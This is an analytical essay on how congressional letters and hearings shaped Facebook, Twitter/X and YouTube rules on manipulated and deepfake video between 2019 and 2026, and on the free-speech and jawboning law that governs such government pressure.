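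The case for Schiff's influence is weakest at YouTube, which had removed the slowed clip in May 2019, before his letter. Its February 2020 post mostly restated the policy it had used to remove the clip.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, also pressed the platforms, writing to 11 social media companies on 2 October 2019. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019), they urged the companies to develop industry standards for sharing, removing and archiving synthetic content. This bipartisan request was more specific than Schiff's questions. Later that month Twitter announced that it would write a rule and consult the public on it. The senators' letter may have influenced that decision, but Twitter had already told Schiff in July that it was "carefully investigating" the problem.

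The House hearing of 8 January 2020, held by a committee other than Schiff's, is the most likely explanation for the date of Facebook's announcement. The company published its ban two days before Bickert testified, and she could tell the subcommittee that it had "just announced a new policy". Newcomb (2020), in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game*, described the ban as an effort to show regulators that Facebook was acting before the election.

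Pelosi and Biden had both attacked the platforms for letting manipulated videos of them spread. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) judged that Twitter's narrow grounds for deletion were unlikely to satisfy them. The wording of the rules offers some evidence of what influenced them. Twitter listed changes to a recording's "timing" among the alterations it would consider, which exactly fits the slowed clip of Pelosi. Facebook wrote a rule that did not cover the clip, although Schiff had asked about it by name and Pelosi had publicly accused the company of lying. If Facebook was responding to political pressure, its rule still left out what the politicians most wanted.

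Schiff's letters probably had a more modest effect. His office shared the replies with the press, which made it harder for a company to enter the election year without a rule on manipulated video. There is no direct evidence that any of the three companies would have failed to adopt one if he had not written.

### Meta's turn from removal to labels

A crude video of Biden led Facebook to end its ban in 2024. In the original footage, from October 2022, Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, at her direction, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, and a user posted the seven-second clip with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". The post had fewer than 30 views, but another user's complaint about it eventually reached the Oversight Board.

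On 5 February 2024 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up the edited video of Biden. Meta's rule did not apply because the editor had not used AI or made Biden appear to say anything he hadn't said. A majority of the board also thought the looping was obvious. The board criticised the rule as "incoherent" and too narrow "to meet any conceivable objective". It wanted Meta to cover audio, include things people had not done as well as things they had not said, and stop distinguishing deepfakes from cheapfakes. It also found a drafting error in the Community Standards (Meta, 2020). Read literally, the rule applied to videos that would mislead viewers into believing that AI had made them, which was presumably the reverse of what Meta meant.

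These criticisms closely matched those Facebook had heard in January 2020, but the board proposed a different remedy from the one Pelosi's office had wanted. It recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and label it instead. It also warned that labels could mislead if Meta attached them to only a small share of altered material, because people might trust anything unlabeled.

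Meta accepted all three of the board's recommendations in April 2024. In *Altered Video of President Biden*, it said it would begin labelling AI-generated video, audio and images in May. In July, about four months before the 2024 presidential election, it would stop removing videos solely under the ban Facebook had introduced for the 2020 election. Meta cited a survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, in which 82 per cent favoured warning labels on AI content showing people saying things they had not said.

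Meta said it had implemented "in full" the recommendation to cover all methods of editing. That was an overstatement, because its new "Made with AI" label depended on technical signals of AI or on users' disclosure, and neither the Biden loop nor the 2019 Pelosi video would have qualified. Meta could choose to put a more prominent label on any digitally altered media with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. In a later case from the Philippines, the Oversight Board found that Meta should have put that label on a digitally altered, photorealistic video but had not. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) called for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content and for better detection tools.

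Since 2019, Facebook had relied on fact-checkers to label cheapfakes and trigger their demotion. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections. A note does not reduce a post's distribution. If someone posted the slowed Pelosi clip on Facebook today, no American fact-checker could trigger its demotion. Meta would also have no rule specifically against it, though the clip could still break another standard.

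### The rules at X and YouTube in 2026

Twitter's rule survived, at least on paper, after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and later renamed it X. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits deceptively altered media, including media whose "timing" has been changed, if it can cause "widespread confusion on public issues" or serious harm. Twitter did not list confusion about public issues among the harms in its 2020 rule, so the current text gives X stronger grounds for acting against a clip like the Pelosi one. The policy also allows X to do nothing when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading.

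X's protection for satire has become less explicit. Its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) generally allowed memes and satire that caused no significant confusion about the media's authenticity. The current version mentions only sharing "in non-deceptive ways". X said in its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) that it had merged its authenticity policies without removing or changing any language. Either it dropped the exemption in an earlier revision or that description was inaccurate.

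Enforcement is harder to judge than the text of the rules. Musk promoted a warning for "edited visuals" in January 2026, but PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) found few details of how it would work. In March, X said it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing how they had made them. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) pointed out that this rule was narrow. It did not cover election videos or any video from someone outside the programme.

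YouTube has changed its test the least. Its *Elections misinformation policies* still refers to content "technically manipulated or doctored" in a misleading way that may pose a serious risk of egregious harm. The main addition is a tool that searches AI-generated videos for a person's face. In March 2026 YouTube opened it to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, who can review matches and request removal under its privacy rules (*Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*). The tool could help the candidate in Schiff's bribe scenario, whether or not the fake video included invented speech. It would do little about slowed genuine footage, which is not AI-generated.

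### The August 2026 letter to Meta

On 17 August 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, and 18 House colleagues, including Pelosi, wrote to Zuckerberg about the coming midterm elections. They called Meta's approach inadequate, citing the end of its US fact-checking and deepfakes of candidates in the Texas and Georgia Senate races (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). One deepfake, used in an advertisement, was a lifelike video of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, speaking to the camera.

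Several of the nine questions resembled Schiff's from 2019, including what rules applied to deepfakes of candidates outside paid advertising and how long Meta took on average to remove them. The members also asked for figures Schiff had not requested, including the staff and budget for election work in 2020, 2024 and 2026, and how much misinformation Community Notes had flagged compared with the fact-checkers. Jackson (2026), in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, reported that Meta did not respond to KQED's request for comment. The members gave the company until 18 September to reply, about six weeks before the vote.

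## The free-speech objections to the rules and to the pressure

### Satire and harmful impersonation

One of the sharpest objections at Schiff's June 2019 hearing came from a fellow Democrat, Jim Himes of Connecticut. Danielle Citron had proposed that platforms should, by default, take down video they had identified as manipulated to show people doing or saying things they never did. She thought this covered the 2019 Pelosi video. Himes called that "one of the more scary things" he had heard all morning, according to the House Intelligence Committee transcript. He also thought the clip was awful, but he saw a difference between Russian operatives posting it and *Mad* magazine running it as a joke. He wanted to protect the tradition of "satirizing people like us who richly deserve being satirized".

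Satirists and propagandists both slow, splice and dub footage, so a moderator often cannot tell a joke from a smear by the editing alone. Companies also have a reason to delete too much, because they risk more criticism for leaving up a notorious fake than for deleting an obscure joke. Clint Watts, another witness, recalled an *Onion* spoof that used doctored pictures of Joe Biden polishing a sports car in the White House driveway. He warned that if every altered video had to come down, private companies would be policing anything anyone had ever changed "for any reason".

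Watts preferred that reviewers start with posts that were spreading unusually fast, might cause violence, or concerned elected officials and public institutions. But he wanted platforms to take down posts about officials while checking them, and then to supply context. That rule would also have covered *The Onion*'s pictures of Biden, which would have been taken down and then restored with an explanation that weakened the satire.

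Citron answered that she did not want to remove all deepfakes. She would exempt satire and parody, and remove a fake when it impersonated someone in a way that was false and harmed their reputation. She thought Facebook had been right to leave up the Zuckerberg deepfake, because in context it was plainly a comment on the company's own rules. In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019), she also argued that some fakes themselves damage free speech, because listeners judge a statement partly by who made it and cannot do that if the speaker is an impostor.

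Her distinction works well for the Zuckerberg video, which few people could have believed, and fairly well for the Pelosi clip, which had no visible joke and fooled many commenters. It is harder to apply to satire that some viewers believe. Representative Joaquin Castro pointed out that many people do not realise *Onion* articles are satire. A video posted as a joke on a comedy page can also deceive people when somebody reposts it without the page's name. Moderators would have to judge the post and its audience as well as the video, and would sometimes get it wrong.

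### Citron's proposal for Section 230

Citron wanted Congress to give platforms a legal reason to take such judgements seriously. She proposed limiting Section 230 immunity to a service that "engages in reasonable content moderation practices". A court would look at how the company handled harmful content overall, so the company would not lose its immunity over one bad decision.

Devin Nunes of California, the committee's senior Republican, objected that everything would then depend on the meaning of "reasonable". Citron replied that courts define reasonable conduct all the time in negligence cases, and that a decade of content moderation had produced practices they could use as a guide. She also corrected Representative Peter Welch, who thought she wanted platforms treated as publishers. She said that would make them strictly liable for defamation, which she did not want.

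Judging the whole system would reduce the pressure to delete every doubtful post but not eliminate it. A company could not be sure its practices were reasonable until a court ruled on them, and it would have to pay lawyers to get that ruling. This would burden small platforms most. The change also would not have given Pelosi an easy case against Facebook. Losing immunity does not make a company liable, and as a public official she would still have had to prove defamation with "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the material was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

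### What legislators could not simply order

Representative Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, said a relative had shared an invented claim that members of Congress could retire on full pensions after one term. Citron told him that this was "totally protected speech" and cited *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a federal law. Six justices found the law unconstitutional. Four of them held that falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment and that the usual remedy for a lie is to answer it. The other two applied a less demanding test and thought a narrower law might survive.

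Citron stressed in her written testimony that all nine justices in *Alvarez* accepted some regulation of false statements that cause harm. Defamation and fraud are the familiar examples. Under that decision, a legislature can probably punish a deepfake that defames a candidate, but it cannot ban political videos just because they are false.

California tested that limit in 2024 with two laws. One prohibited people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive content about an election around the time it was held, and the other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, also sued, and X challenged the law on platforms. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel".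 In August 2025 he struck down both, the first under the First Amendment and the second because it conflicted with Section 230.

The first law tried to protect satire that carried a label as large as the biggest text in the video. Kohls objected that on his video the label would fill the screen. At the 2019 hearing, Representative Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican, suggested telling viewers in advance that a video was satire, though he admitted that the need to do so was "kind of pathetic". A company may make this its own rule, but the California case shows how hard it is for a state to impose it.

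Not every challenge has succeeded. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, without deciding whether it was constitutional. She found that Kohls, who labelled his videos as parody, had not shown that the law threatened him, and that his fellow plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue.

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Facebook, YouTube and Twitter could lawfully adopt bans in 2020 that a legislature probably could not have enacted. This made the companies useful to Schiff, but it also gave his critics their best argument, that an official should not obtain through private companies what the Constitution prevents him from ordering.

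### Who decides what is misleading

Nunes did not object to the removal of the Pelosi video. He complained that videos of Republicans stayed up, that platforms mostly banned conservatives, and that "it is all in who is building the filter". Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, added that some fact-checkers "insert their opinion".

The objection holds even if everyone acts in good faith. To apply a rule on manipulated media, someone has to decide whether an edit misleads and how much harm it could do, and people more readily notice unfairness to their own side. Democrats did this too, as when Pelosi's deputy chief of staff called the openly edited Fox Business montage "doctored". If her staff had been enforcing a platform's rules that week, they might have removed a piece of ordinary political mockery.

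Citron replied that companies would review videos after someone reported them or when they began to go viral, rather than filter them at upload, because no software could reliably detect deepfakes at that stage. Companies would ask the same questions whichever party the subject belonged to. This avoids the errors of an automatic system, but people must still decide which reports to act on, and organised supporters of one party can flood a company with complaints about the other.

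Jack Clark of OpenAI suggested that academics could develop open standards for judging whether a recording was fake, with advice from the companies and audits by outside scientists. He said this "might take the political aspects out". Such standards would help with factual questions, such as whether someone slowed a clip to three-quarter speed, because Republicans and Democrats could run the same forensic test. But Doermann, the forensics expert, told the committee that almost everything online has been modified in some way, if only by cropping or colour adjustment. Even with a standard for detecting changes, people would still have to decide which ones matter.

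Nunes offered no figures for his claim of bias, and later research suggests that raw counts alone would not have proved it. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users after the 2020 election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were about four times as likely to be suspended as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule could therefore produce the imbalance Nunes described. The study concerned suspended accounts, so it does not show whether reviewers judged manipulated video fairly.

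### A chairman's letter as pressure

Jawboning is pressure by officials on private companies to restrict speech, without a law or order. A committee chairman who asks a company what it did about a particular video does not need to make a threat, because the company already knows what powers he has. It also has little reason to resist on a user's behalf, since losing Section 230 protection could hurt Facebook's business far more than deleting one stranger's clip would. The user may never learn that an official was involved.

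Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet regulation, made this criticism of Schiff directly in *Congressional Jawboning of Internet Services Isn't Actionable* (2021), though he was writing about Schiff's early 2019 letters on vaccine misinformation rather than the deepfake letters. He argued that all such congressional letters are "backed by a coercive threat" of punitive legislation. But he also opposed having courts treat a platform's decisions as government action whenever a politician had complained, because he thought the result would be worse than the jawboning.

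In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter documents that revealed a more troubling example. In November 2020, staff of Schiff's committee had asked Twitter to remove posts about committee employees and to suspend several accounts, including the journalist Paul Sperry's. The staff regarded the posts as harassment connected to conspiracy theories. Twitter refused, although it later suspended Sperry. The request did not concern manipulated video, but it named people and asked Twitter to remove them, which none of the reported questions in the July 2019 letters did.

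Schiff's defenders can answer that persuasion is part of a politician's job. Members of Congress could hardly oversee an industry if they could not ask how it worked or criticize its conduct. The companies also felt able to say no. Twitter turned down the committee's staff. Facebook kept the Pelosi clip up, told Schiff so, and then wrote a rule that did not cover the clip.

### Persuasion and coercion

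The courts have tried to separate such pressure from unlawful threats since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. A Rhode Island commission on youth morality had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Supreme Court held that the state had created a system of informal censorship. The commission had no power to prosecute or fine anyone, so Schiff's lack of power to punish Facebook does not by itself make his pressure lawful.

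In *National Rifle Association of America v. Maria T. Vullo*, Justice Sotomayor (2024) reaffirmed that rule for a unanimous Court. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that if this was true, she had unlawfully used her power over the insurer to punish the NRA's speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that officials may try to "convince" a private company but may not "coerce" it.

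Lower courts have used four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, the official's authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately in *Vullo*, called such factors "guideposts", and NetChoice, a technology trade association, reads him as warning courts not to treat them as rigid requirements. The factors point mostly towards treating Schiff's letters of July 2019 as persuasion.

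- **Wording and tone.** The letters were urgent but not menacing. VOA quoted a warning that platforms could "catapult a compelling lie into the conversations of millions", followed by questions about policy and research.
- **Authority.** Schiff could demand testimony and documents and could propose a bill. He could not fine a company, revoke a licence or offer to overlook a violation, as Vullo allegedly had.
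- **Perception.** In their replies, as Kern reported, Facebook and Twitter defended leaving versions of the video up, which is not how a frightened company usually answers.
- **Consequences.** None of the reported passages mentioned a penalty. But Schiff had asked a month earlier, in public, whether it was time to end the platforms' immunity.

Schiff's question about immunity is the best evidence for coercion, since the companies would have remembered it when the letters arrived, but it is still fairly weak. He asked it of a witness at a hearing and did not tie immunity to how the companies handled any video. His hint in June 2020 about removing the immunity came closer to a threat, but all three companies had published their rules by then.

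### The vaccine letters in court

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons sued Schiff in January 2020 on almost exactly this theory. The group, which publishes articles on vaccines, said his vaccine letters to Google, Facebook and Amazon had led technology companies to make its work harder to find. It cited his question about Section 230 at the deepfake hearing as the threat behind the letters. It claimed the companies understood that he might target their immunity if they ignored his wishes on vaccines.

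Judge Contreras (2021) dismissed the case in *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons, Inc. et al v. Schiff*. He found that the letters did not mention the association or contain threatening language, and that the remarks at the hearing did not mention vaccines. Judge Rogers (2022), writing for a three-judge panel, upheld the dismissal on appeal in *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons, Inc. v. Adam Schiff*. The court held that the association lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because it had not plausibly traced its losses to Schiff. Facebook and Twitter had announced some of the disputed changes before the hearing that allegedly coerced them. The court also found it implausible that "an isolated inquiry by a single Member of Congress" had changed policy at several unrelated companies.

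Someone whose video was removed under the 2020 rules would have a slightly better argument on timing than the association did, since all three companies published those rules after Schiff's July letters. They would still have to show that the letters caused the rules, and there is little evidence that they did. Their case would be weaker than the association's in one respect, because Schiff openly encouraged the companies to "consider additional steps" in the vaccine letters, while his reported questions in the deepfake letters were only about what the companies were doing.

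The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gave Schiff a further defence. It protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts, and Contreras held that it covered both the hearing and the letters because legislators need information to make laws. Rogers did not decide that question. In a dispute over Representative Scott Perry's phone, the D.C. Circuit (2023) rejected his claim that a member's informal fact-finding is always privileged. Schiff would probably still have kept his immunity, because letters from a committee chairman about a recent hearing are closer to formal legislative work than Perry's private messages were.

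A member of Congress of either party can therefore press a company quite hard with little risk of being held accountable in court. The House Office of General Counsel (2025), representing the Republican-controlled House, cited the Schiff case in a brief denying that members had coerced Columbia University. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a doctor's suit against 20 senators over a subpoena, again on the ground of legislative immunity (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

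### Official pressure since 2024

Executive officials do not have that immunity, but people who sue them also struggle to prove that the officials caused the restrictions. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled against them by 6 votes to 3 in June 2024 because, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, they lacked standing to seek an injunction. The majority accepted that officials had played a part in some moderation decisions. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement, so each plaintiff had to connect a particular restriction to a particular official and show that it was likely to happen again. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one of the users had done so.

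*Vullo* and *Murthy* together leave a clear prohibition that is hard for ordinary users to enforce. The NRA knew it was the target and could describe the alleged threat, but a user whose video loses most of its audience usually doesn't know whether an official targeted it or made a threat. Even the NRA eventually lost. A federal appeals court dismissed its suit against Vullo in 2025, holding that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

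The *Murthy* plaintiffs got further by settling. In March 2026 the Trump administration agreed to a consent decree that bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies, for ten years, from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The decree does not bind Congress. The administration also agreed with the plaintiffs, so it had little reason to contest their claims.

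A demand for information can also be unlawful if an official uses it to punish speech. In May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order against Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general. He had demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after it reported that X placed advertisements beside extremist posts. The court found that he was probably retaliating. Schiff's letters differed because the companies were free not to answer and he was not punishing them for anything they had said.

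Trump had made his own jawboning claim in 2021, when he sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol. He argued that threats from Democratic lawmakers had turned the companies' decisions into government censorship. A judge rejected that theory in the Twitter case in 2022. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, Meta settled for $25 million, X for about $10 million and YouTube for $24.5 million. By then he headed the government that regulates all three companies, so the payments are poor evidence that his claim was sound.
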